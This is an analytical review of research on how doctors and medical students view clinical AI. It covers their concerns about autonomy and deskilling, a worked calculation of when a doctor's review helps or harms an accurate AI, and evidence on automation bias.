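"Accurate" is a stronger description than "delivering what it promises", but it doesn't mean "more accurate than the physician". Among the students, 88.8% counted fewer medical errors as a possible advantage of AI. But about 86% agreed that a lack of information could make it useless in unforeseen situations, and 91% that it can't empathise or take account of a patient's emotional state. A student with those doubts could reasonably assume that the physician had noticed something the algorithm had missed.

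These answers are better evidence of what 19-year-olds expected of doctors in 2019 than of how doctors see their own work now. The students were in their first days of medical school, three years before ChatGPT was released, and 64% did not feel well informed about AI in medicine.

A better question would include the accuracy of both the AI and the doctor, for example: "In cases like this one, the AI has been right 85 times out of 100, and doctors with your experience 70 times. You disagree with it and can't find out why. Whose answer do you follow?" Neither team asked anything like this, so their results show that doctors and students value human control, but not how much accuracy they would give up to keep it.

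### From advice to instruction

Clinicians usually describe AI as a tool, which implies that they can choose not to use it. Some doubt that they will keep that choice. Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, ran a pilot survey of 42 people in the UK about what such guidance should contain. Patients and health professionals were the two largest groups, so the answers don't come from clinicians alone. The respondents mostly wanted AI to support professionals. One wrote that "AI can back this up but must not dictate." Smith and Ives summarise a common feeling that professionals are safe for now because they can ignore the AI, but that they will later have to follow it.

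One respondent feared that professionals might lose confidence in their own judgement and the freedom to use it under their regulators' rules. Another objected to making clinicians responsible for AI unless they have "a viable option to not use it", and complained that people in authority "who have never seen a patient" were imposing such systems.

Dutch hospital doctors described in more detail how AI advice could become binding in practice without anyone ordering them to follow it. For *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians*, Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of these doctors between December 2024 and March 2025. The doctors accepted AI for standard decisions, where they would follow a protocol anyway, but were more worried about patients who don't fit the protocol. If a department comes to treat the AI's output as the norm, only doctors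 who depart from it have to explain themselves. Professional autonomy was one of the few aspects of their work where they saw AI's influence as mainly negative.

A radiologist in the study said that with a protocol "a human can argue why they deviate from it", whereas an algorithm "has no idea when it should or shouldn't do that". This is a fair description of older decision software, but a language model can at least generate an argument for an exception. The worry about norms applies to both, because it concerns how colleagues and managers treat the output.

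Lamberts and colleagues deliberately let the doctors define AI for themselves, and the doctors' examples ranged from ChatGPT to software that predicts missed appointments. Few of the doctors used AI much in routine care, so their account of narrowing discretion was a forecast rather than a report of experience. The forecast is plausible, and it resembles what guidelines and audits have already done.

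Clinicians who care for patients with several long-term illnesses have more reason than most to fear a rigid AI system. For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 of them in England: 13 GPs or GP trainees, three nurse practitioners, two pharmacists and two geriatricians. Most considered a fictional patient who needed an antidepressant that would not interact badly with her other medicines or worsen her other illnesses. The nurses and pharmacists instead discussed a decision about diabetes or blood pressure medication, which was closer to their usual work. All 20 had to imagine using an AI tool that the wider project had not yet developed.

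The participants typically expected AI to make decisions safer and better. But they wanted to see the reasons for a recommendation so that an experienced clinician could make the final decision. They also feared that AI would harm their relationships with patients. Thirteen of the 20 said that treating patients with several diseases often meant going outside the guidelines, which mostly deal with one disease at a time. One said "There is no answer there" about trying to weigh depression against kidney failure when the guidelines conflict.

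That remark complicates any comparison of accuracy. An AI system could be better than a GP at predicting whether a drug will damage Janet's kidneys, but it can't be more accurate about whether she should accept that risk to feel less depressed, because that depends on what matters to her. When clinicians say that a person must decide, they may be thinking of cases like this rather than of whether a scan shows a tumour.

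Participants in four of the seven studies reviewed by Grosser and colleagues were more hopeful about junior doctors. They thought AI could strengthen doctors' decision-making, particularly that of the less experienced, by confirming their decisions, offering ideas and helping them follow guidelines. A junior doctor who can check a plan with AI at night may act with more confidence and wake fewer consultants. It is less clear that she has gained autonomy, because she may now rely on the software for reassurance instead of a senior colleague, and she loses the explanation that colleague could have given when she was wrong.

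### Losing judgement or never forming it

Relying on a machine can cause trainees to lose a skill (deskilling) or keep them from ever acquiring it ("never-skilling"). A consultant who stops reading heart tracings unaided may get worse at it, but a trainee who has always had software read them has never learned how.

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence on trainees in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. Between March and June 2026 they interviewed 17 qualified doctors in south-west Germany who were training to be general practitioners. Unlike most participants in the older studies, these doctors used AI regularly. Fifteen used it at least several times a week, mostly ChatGPT or the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service. Fourteen of the 17 used it for ideas, such as diagnoses they hadn't considered. Nine used it to check a judgement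 they had already made, and one of them explained why this was tempting in general practice: "you're on your own and don't have a senior physician at hand."

Fourteen of the 17 trainees said that the decision stays with the physician. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." This was easy for them to say because they could close a chatbot they disagreed with. They mostly used free apps on their own devices, and seven of their practices had no built-in AI. The Dutch doctors were worried about AI whose recommendations are part of the hospital's routine, where other people notice when a doctor rejects one.

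People may also misjudge their own independence. Seven trainees warned that doctors are tempted to accept plausible answers uncritically, but only three described a case where they had been at risk of being strongly swayed themselves. Four thought that younger or less experienced doctors were more easily influenced.

Eleven trainees still feared that doctors would lose the ability to think independently and critically, and eight expected doctors to know fewer facts. One trainee said "my memory decreases" because "I can look it up at any time". Interviews can't measure whether skills have declined.

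Most of these remarks express a fear of deskilling, but some are closer to never-skilling. Four trainees thought that AI would weaken doctors' research skills or narrow their learning. "You just learn so selectively," one said. A doctor who asks a chatbot about one patient with chest pain misses the other things she would have picked up by reading a whole chapter on it. But ten of the 17 trainees said that AI helped them acquire knowledge, and five saw little or no effect on formal training. The trainees still preferred to ask an experienced colleague when they were very unsure.

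These trainees can't tell us much about never-skilling from experience. They were, on average, in the fourth year of specialty training, so most had probably finished medical school before chatbots became common. The people who might never form certain skills are now students, and they would struggle to notice what they are missing. This may be why doctors so often worry about this danger for people younger than themselves. Participants in the 2025 review, for instance, feared a loss of expertise especially among younger doctors.

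Established doctors in the study by Lamberts and colleagues explained how never-skilling would come about. Doctors build experience by repeatedly making decisions and performing procedures. "You need flight hours," said a surgeon. If AI takes over much of the diagnostic reasoning or surgical planning, doctors will have fewer chances to practise. The Dutch doctors disagreed about how much this matters. Some thought doctors would no longer need certain routine analytical skills or memorised facts. Others said only a doctor with deep knowledge could judge the AI's recommendations and carry on safely if the technology failed.

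Whether losing knowledge matters depends on the doctor's future role. If the AI is reliable and always available, forgetting drug doses may matter as little as forgetting how to do long division. But nearly all of these doctors and trainees also expect to check the AI and make the final decision, and for that they need the knowledge they fear losing. A trainee interviewed by Dreher and colleagues said that to notice that the AI is wrong, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." A trainee who knows less gets more help from the AI but is less able to catch its mistakes. Clinicians who expect to learn less and still supervise the AI have not explained how they will do both.

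Medical students often talk about whether they will have a job. Chan, Young and Parekh (2025), in *Medical students' and faculty members' perceptions and experiences of AI integration*, combined 26 papers covering 4,380 students and 75 teachers, and job security came up in 16 of them. One response, from a 2022 German survey by Jussupow and colleagues, was that computers would replace physicians, who would "only fulfil an assistant job". Others expected to keep their jobs if they learned to use AI, saying that "doctors who can use artificial intelligence will replace doctors who can't use it."

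Participants also feared that doctors would become passive overseers and lose their autonomy. This differs from a fear of unemployment, because a passive overseer still has a job and may even have the formal right to decide, but has little reason to use it.

The large number of students makes this evidence look a little stronger than it is. Eighteen of the 26 papers relied on surveys with open-ended questions, which respondents tend to answer in a sentence or two, and few of the papers report whether participants received a definition of AI. Jussupow and colleagues' survey is also one of the 26 papers in Chan's review and one of the seven in the 2025 autonomy review, so some students' answers appear in both.

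### Choosing a specialty

Students who expect AI to take over a specialty, or just to shrink it, have a reason to avoid it, and these expectations have hurt radiology most. McLennan and colleagues summarise several surveys. In one, published in 2020 by Sit and colleagues, 49% of 484 UK medical students said that AI made them less likely to consider a career in radiology. In a 2019 survey by Gong and colleagues, only 29% of 322 Canadian students agreed that AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them.

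These are statements about preferences, and a student who says she is less likely to consider radiology may never have wanted to do it. In a Swiss survey by van Hoek and colleagues, 26% of the students who did not plan to become radiologists gave AI as one of their reasons, but the survey included only 55 students.

Most students in the papers Chan and colleagues reviewed thought AI would most affect specialties built on interpreting data, such as radiology, histopathology and dermatology. One student preferred internal medicine, expecting AI not to replace it "over my lifetime". This made sense when medical AI mostly meant software that recognised patterns in images. But language models lead in diagnosis from text, which is much of an internist's work, so a student who now chooses internal medicine for this reason may be choosing a field where they will compete with AI.

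Which jobs will change depends on more than AI's accuracy, because every specialty includes work that no diagnostic test measures. Doctors tend to notice this more about their own specialty than about others. They know more about what their own job involves, but they also have more reason to believe that it is safe. Radiologists in one of the studies in the 2025 review said that their wide range of demanding tasks protected them from deskilling. Some of the German GP trainees expected radiologists and pathologists to end up mainly confirming and monitoring the AI's diagnoses, while 11 of the 17 considered the human side of medicine, such as trust and knowing a patient's family, irreplaceable. Van Hoek and colleagues also found that students rated AI's threat to radiology as more likely than radiologists did.

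AI can also attract doctors. Grosser and colleagues interviewed seven hospital doctors, one of whom would choose an employer that used AI over a similar one that didn't.

### What if the AI really is better?

Lorenzini, Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues (2024), in *The “Magical Theory” of AI in Medicine*, analysed 30 interviews from 2021 and 2022 with senior people who dealt with medical AI professionally, nine of whom had a background in medicine. Some described AI as faster, cheaper and more accurate than physicians at recognising patterns and processing data, and argued from this that it might replace them. Most wanted it to assist physicians instead. Deference came up mainly as a danger, with doctors deferring too much and losing their power to decide. These accounts of the future largely leave out the doctor who keeps her job, knows that the software is usually right and deliberately follows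 it on certain questions.

Some of Smith and Ives's respondents assumed that AI would always be imperfect and need human oversight, while others thought it might one day be at least as safe as a professional. A few wondered what the AI would be for if the professional still made every decision and carried all the responsibility.

Clinicians may want the final say for different reasons. Some of the seven German hospital doctors said that AI can't replace clinical experience. That is a claim about who decides better, and evidence could overturn it for a given task. Some also argued that doctors should stay in charge because they are legally accountable. Better software would not answer that argument, though a change in the law might. Asking clinicians only whether the doctor should decide doesn't separate these two reasons, so it would help to ask them why.

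Attitudes may also shift as doctors use AI more. Zhang and colleagues sorted their respondents into "optimists" and "pragmatists" and found that doctors who rated themselves as good at using medical AI had about three times the odds of being optimists. Optimists were also more likely to put an AI system's efficacy above their own autonomy, but this is partly circular, because that answer helped classify them as optimists. Zhang and colleagues think experience produces the optimism. It is equally possible that optimists are more likely to try the software, and a single survey can't show which came first.

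## Does a doctor's review make an accurate AI better or worse?

In experiments where the AI beats unaided doctors, doctors who use it usually outperform unaided doctors, but they rarely do better than the AI alone and often do worse. Doctors are usually asked to review an AI's answers so that they can catch its mistakes, but they can also overrule it when it is right. As the AI becomes more accurate, there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers that a doctor might overrule.

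### The case against review

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in their *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, it will also be better than a doctor and AI together. In a passage that Southwick quotes, they conclude that "as AI improves, having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care." They are replying to people such as the physician Robert Wachter, who expects AI-aided doctors to provide the best care and AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class".

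Their claim covers taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. This exception is consistent with the rest of their argument, and it would no longer apply if the software improved enough.

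Emanuel and colleagues compare medicine with chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. According to Medical Economics' summary of the essay, computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers by 2017. Human help therefore seems to have stayed useful for some years after computers became the better players, so the comparison doesn't support removing doctors as soon as AI outperforms them. Doctors may also know something about a patient that nobody has entered into the computer, whereas a chess player and a computer see the same board.

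The American Medical Association disagrees with the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). His question may be a good one about what patients want, but it doesn't address whether the doctor's review improves the AI's answer.

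Two of the essay's four authors could profit if people accept its conclusion. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company run by his son and co-author, Neal Khosla. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the thesis plausible, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. The association that represents American doctors also has an interest in the answer. These conflicts of interest are a good reason to check the evidence, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

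### The arithmetic of overriding

Whether review helps on a given task depends on three numbers:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy.
- *h* is the share of the AI's errors that the doctor corrects.
- *f* is the share of the AI's right answers that the doctor spoils.

Suppose a doctor reviews an AI's reading of 2,000 scans, corrects 40% of its errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The table shows the results for two AI systems. The figures are invented for illustration.

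| | AI is 80% accurate | AI is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AI's right answers | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| AI's errors | 400 | 100 |
| Errors the doctor corrects | 160 | 40 |
| Right answers the doctor spoils | 80 | 95 |
| Right answers after review | 1,680 (84%) | 1,845 (92.25%) |

The doctor is equally skilled in both columns. Her review improves the weaker system by four percentage points but worsens the stronger one by almost three, because the stronger one has many more right answers that she can mistakenly change.

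In general, accuracy after review is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*. The first part is the right answers that survive, and the second is the errors that the doctor fixes. Review helps only if she fixes more than she spoils, which means that (1 − *a*)*h* must be greater than *af*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Review therefore breaks even when the AI's accuracy is *h*/(*h* + *f*). For this doctor, that is 0.40/0.45, or about 89%.

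For a yes-or-no question, the doctor's review improves accuracy only if more than half of her changes are correct. With the 95% system, she changes 135 answers, and only 40 of those changes are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of this rule. If the AI is more accurate than the human, and the human never changes an answer they both reached, the pair is more accurate than either alone only when the human's overrides are right more often than wrong.

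Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. At that accuracy, a doctor who caught every one of the AI's errors would improve on it only if she changed fewer than one in 999 of its right answers to wrong ones. If she caught 40% of the errors, the limit would be about one in 2,500.

But the formula doesn't support the essay's claim, by Emanuel and colleagues, that hybrids do worse than AI alone whenever AI alone is better than humans alone. The doctor in the table could be right only 70% of the time without help and still improve the 80%-accurate system. Her effect depends on whether she can tell which of the AI's answers to change, and her own average accuracy is only a rough guide to that.

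*h* and *f* may also change as the AI improves. A doctor who learns that most of her overrides are mistakes may make fewer of them. If she stops overriding altogether, her review no longer affects accuracy and only adds cost and delay. A better AI's remaining errors may be ones that nobody can spot, which would lower *h*, or bizarre ones that any doctor would notice, which would raise it. A doctor's record with last year's system therefore may not hold for the next one.

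### What doctors' corrections look like in practice

Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven data sets in which clinicians answered alone, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. Their published counts are enough to calculate *h* and *f* for each task. The last column gives the AI accuracy above which the same pattern of corrections would do more harm than good.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | *h* | *f* | Break-even |
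|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 77% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 62% |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 75% |
| Small-bowel lesions on capsule video | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 89% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 86% |
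| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% | 88% |

In the top four rows, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and their final decisions with the AI were worse than the AI's alone. Complementarity, where the combination is more accurate than either alone, appeared only in the bottom three rows, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI.

In the first four tasks, clinicians appear to have fallen behind the AI because they deferred to it too little. In about 95% of the cases where the AI was right and the clinician's final answer was wrong, the clinician had started with a wrong answer and stuck to it after seeing the AI's. Campagner and colleagues instead call the failure a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. But on the bleeding-risk videos, clinicians fixed 49% of the AI's errors, a larger share than on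 the colorectal videos, where they improved on the AI. They fell behind on the bleeding-risk videos because they gave wrong final answers in 16% of the cases the AI had got right.

None of these AIs was more than 83% accurate, and five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so the studies are poor evidence of how clinicians would treat a system that is right 95% of the time. The invented doctor in the previous example is realistic, though, since her rates are almost the same as those on the colorectal videos.

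### When some mistakes matter more than others

An error count gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary blood test. Suppose that in the 95% example, the 40 errors the doctor corrects are missed cancers, and the 95 errors she introduces each lead only to a needless repeat scan. If a missed cancer does ten times as much harm as a needless scan, she prevents 400 units of harm and causes 95. Her review makes the final answers less accurate but leaves patients better off. With these counts, that happens whenever the average error she corrects is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as the average error she introduces.

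By the same reasoning, a doctor's review can improve accuracy but still hurt patients overall. With the 80% system, the doctor corrects 160 errors and changes 80 right answers to wrong ones. Her review does more harm than good if the errors she introduces are, on average, more than twice as harmful as those she corrects, which could happen if she dismisses real tumours while correcting false alarms.

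*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) weights errors in this way. The current version includes a randomised study from April 2026, in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote management plans for cases from the NOHARM benchmark. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had already rated the possible actions for each case. A moderate error counted eight times as much as a mild one, and a severe error 24 times as much.

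Physicians wrote better plans with AI than without it, but even with scores weighted by harm, they still did worse than many AI systems working alone. The main problem was that physicians left out good advice. Those who used the GPT-5.4 chatbot sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and omitted many appropriate recommendations from its replies.

Omissions also made up more than 80% of the AI systems' own severe errors, and these are hard for a reviewing doctor to catch. Wu and colleagues write that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive." A doctor who reads a plan may spot a dangerous drug, but nothing on the page alerts her to a missing test.

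The scoring probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. The software that graded the plans often counted an action as omitted if the writer implied it without stating it. A physician who always arranges follow-up may not bother to write it down, whereas a language model usually will. It would be useful to know how the scores change when doctors only have to edit the AI's plan instead of writing their own.

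### Doctors with AI against AI alone

The most cited evidence for the *JAMA* essay's thesis is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments from many fields. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results in standard deviations, a common scale for comparing studies that measure different things. Humans and AI together outperformed humans alone by 0.46 when the humans were better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a human lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

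Those figures show the same pattern as the seven clinical data sets, across a much larger body of research. But only about 20 of the experiments were in medicine, and all of them are at least two years old. Human-AI combinations also beat humans alone in 85% of the studies, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, so a hospital that relies on unaided doctors would usually gain by giving them AI. A Google study from late 2026 found such a gain with a recent model. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) report that AI advice to nine primary care doctors raised the share of their plans that followed guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0%.

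Evidence from medicine alone shows the same pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies in clinical settings. AI improved clinicians' performance, especially among junior clinicians, but the two together rarely outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone.

A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues made it well known that doctors can gain little from using an AI that outscores them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, half the physicians with GPT-4 and half with only conventional resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

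Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a better way for doctors and AI to work together would help. They used the same cases and marking scheme, and customised GPT-4 to compare its reasoning with the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 43 first answered with conventional resources only and averaged 75%, which rose to 82% after the AI gave a second opinion. The other 27 had the AI's opinion from the start and averaged 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different.

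This is the best evidence that the large loss in the 2024 trial was avoidable. Everett and colleagues credit their design for avoiding it, because the AI alone scored about as well in both trials. Experience may also have helped, since 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The doctors in the later trial still did not beat the AI. With only 30 answers from the AI alone, that trial could easily have missed a real gap of a few points in the AI's favour.

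The loss was much larger on rare diseases. *RareLens* (2026) tested an AI system of that name on whole cases and counted a success only if every stage was right. The system alone succeeded in 21.3% of cases, doctors using it in 10.0%, and unaided doctors in 0.8%. Access to the AI made doctors about 12 times as successful, but they still succeeded less than half as often as the AI alone. Rare diseases may be the worst case for human review, because a doctor who has never seen a condition has little basis for judging whether the AI is right about it.

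Emanuel and colleagues treat old evidence inconsistently. According to epocrates, they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. But they rely on the 2024 trial, whose model is also long out of date. The age of the evidence probably doesn't weaken their thesis, because newer models are more accurate and doctors now have to be more selective about overriding them.

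A reader's comment below Prasad's reply raises a more serious objection. The facts in written cases have already been checked, so the doctor can correct only the reasoning. In a clinic, she may be the only one checking whether the record is accurate. The commenter describes a live record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening.

If that is right, written cases understate *h*, though the comment doesn't show by how much. But a doctor who finds a false entry in the record could correct it and let the AI try again, which would improve the AI's information without giving her the final say over its diagnosis. For a fair comparison, researchers would give the AI, working alone, everything that a nurse, a questionnaire and the records could supply, then measure whether a doctor's review of its answer still helped.

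### Pooling opinions

Doctors can improve an AI's answer without reviewing it. Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues (2025), in *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance*, used 35 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident physicians made better diagnoses after they saw a list from o1, the best of five models. The researchers also gave the models lists of diagnoses that doctors had written without AI. The models put the correct diagnosis first more often when they were given several doctors' combined lists. A single doctor's list sometimes helped the model and sometimes made it worse.

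These results support using doctors' ideas to inform an AI's decision, which is narrower than the human oversight they are often taken to support. The AI made the final choice, so no doctor had a chance to reject a right answer. The benefit was also reliable only when several doctors contributed.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did this on a much larger scale. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* reports that they took more than 2,000 written cases and 40,000 lists of diagnoses from doctors, gave the same cases to five language models, and simulated different ways of combining the answers. Groups that mixed doctors and models beat individual doctors, individual models, and groups of only doctors or only models. Doctors and models tended to miss different things, so one often had the diagnosis the other lacked.

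Independent opinions can help, but one extra opinion may not be enough. If an AI is right on a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 26% of cases. The AI will be right in 18% of all cases and the doctor in 8%, so unless something about the case shows which of them to believe, the best policy is to follow the AI every time.

If a second independent doctor joins and the majority vote decides, the doctors can overrule the AI only when both disagree with it. Both doctors are right in 64% of the cases the AI gets wrong (*h* = 0.64), and both are wrong in 4% of the cases it gets right (*f* = 0.04). The vote is therefore right in 92.8% of cases, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

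This vote improves on the AI only if the AI's accuracy is below about 94%, so the two doctors would make a 95% accurate AI slightly worse. Requiring three independent doctors to agree before they overrule the AI would raise its accuracy from 95% to 96.8%, but three reviews would be expensive for a gain of less than two percentage points. The calculation also overstates the gain because it treats errors as unrelated, which they seldom are. If one radiologist misses a faint tumour, the next is likely to miss it too.

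Zöller and colleagues' result is encouraging, but newer models have overtaken the ones they tested. Doctors can improve on a more accurate model only if they still get some cases right that it gets wrong. Wu and colleagues' study suggests that they do, even with GPT-5.4. If the physicians had added every recommendation the chatbot gave them to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the chatbot's advice.

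### Who should answer first?

Experiments give little support to making doctors commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer, even though this could help keep their judgment independent. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, notes that a recent review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* recommends the practice. Liu and colleagues found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to the overall score, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

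Having physicians judge a case before seeing the AI's answer didn't help even when the AI was bad. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI that became steadily less reliable. In the last block, when all the AI's answers were wrong, physicians who recorded their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The experiment was small and artificial, so it doesn't show that judging first is harmful, but it is a poor result for a safeguard that is supposed to work when the AI is wrong.

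A likely explanation is that the doctor who gives the first opinion also settles the disagreement. Her independent answer is useful, but she then has to choose between it and the AI's. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians who reviewed an AI's suggestions after making their own diagnosis corrected only 35% to 47% of their initial errors. Most of the losses in Campagner and colleagues' data came from the same reluctance to switch. It may therefore work better to collect the two opinions separately and let somebody else decide between them, as the consensus conference does in German breast screening.

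The AI's answer also needs to be kept independent of the doctor's. Everett and colleagues checked 58 of their cases to see how often all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list. This happened in 3% of cases when the AI answered without seeing the doctor's list, and in 48% when it had seen the list, despite instructions to disregard it. A doctor who tells a chatbot what she suspects and then asks for a second opinion may mostly get her own opinion back, and feel more certain because of it.

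Bihorac suggests that a hospital ask for a demonstration before it buys a diagnostic tool. A doctor and the AI would each record an impression of the same case before seeing the other's, and the vendor would show what happens when they disagree. This is sensible, and the hospital could also follow up a sample of those disagreements to find out who was right. It would then have its own estimates of *h* and *f*, which matter more to its patients than an average from other people's experiments.

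The reviewer could also be another AI. Wu and colleagues found that models from different companies caught more errors when they checked each other's work than when they checked their own, with an average gain of 2.6 points. But the gains depended on using a strong model as the final reviewer, and a badly chosen team could do worse than its best model alone.

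## How do people behave when they supervise a machine that is usually right?

People tend to check a machine less as it proves more reliable, and they lose practice at the work it has taken over. Psychologists and engineers found this in cockpits and control rooms decades before doctors had language models. But people also reject good advice from machines, and the same clinician can do both on one shift. A doctor's chance of catching an AI's error therefore depends on how closely she checks its work and whether she could still do the task herself.

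### Lessons from cockpits and control rooms

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before it happens. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. The American Medical Association's Level III, where treatment goes ahead unless a clinician contests it, is close to level 6.

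Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out in 2000 that one system can have different levels of automation for different parts of a job. They divided the job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, software might analyse a mammogram on its own but leave the decision about recall entirely to a radiologist.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they think operators are unreliable, then ask the same operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention fades within about half an hour. When they have to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a task they now rarely practise. Bainbridge concluded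 that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

Suppose a doctor reviews 20 AI answers each working day. If the AI is 80% accurate, she sees about four errors a day. At 99% she sees one a week, and at 99.9% one every ten weeks. A careful check still takes just as long but almost never finds anything, so it is reasonable for her to spend less time on each answer, but she can't tell in advance which one needs the extra time.

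A machine's consistency, as well as its accuracy, seems to affect how well people supervise it. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers caught far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two opposite mistakes. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting it, as when operators switch off an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason. In medicine, the usual terms for roughly the same things are automation bias and algorithm aversion. Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers or managers automate a job without considering how people will then perform.

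### Accepting wrong advice

A clinician who sensibly follows a very accurate AI will sometimes make a mistake because the AI is wrong. Automation bias involves accepting an answer without enough checking, so such a mistake isn't necessarily an example of it.

The best-known medical experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews it along with eight other primary studies. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists much less, but still cut their accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%.

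*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

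Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The advice contained errors in only half of the flawed group's cases, so performance in those cases probably fell by more than the averages show.

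Both experiments show that doctors relied on the advice, but they compare bad advice with good advice rather than with none. A physician who spotted every planted error would still have lacked the good advice the other group received. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained group, as Sánchez notes, so it shows that training didn't make physicians immune to bad advice, but not whether training helped.

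In a smaller eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI missed the cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study had only ten readers and a test set full of AI errors, but the AI clearly seems to have made them worse at finding those cancers.

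We can't tell from these experiments how often automation bias harms patients, because the researchers included far more errors than a good system would make. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. If automation bias made radiologists miss some cancers, they caught more than enough others with the AI's help to make up for it.

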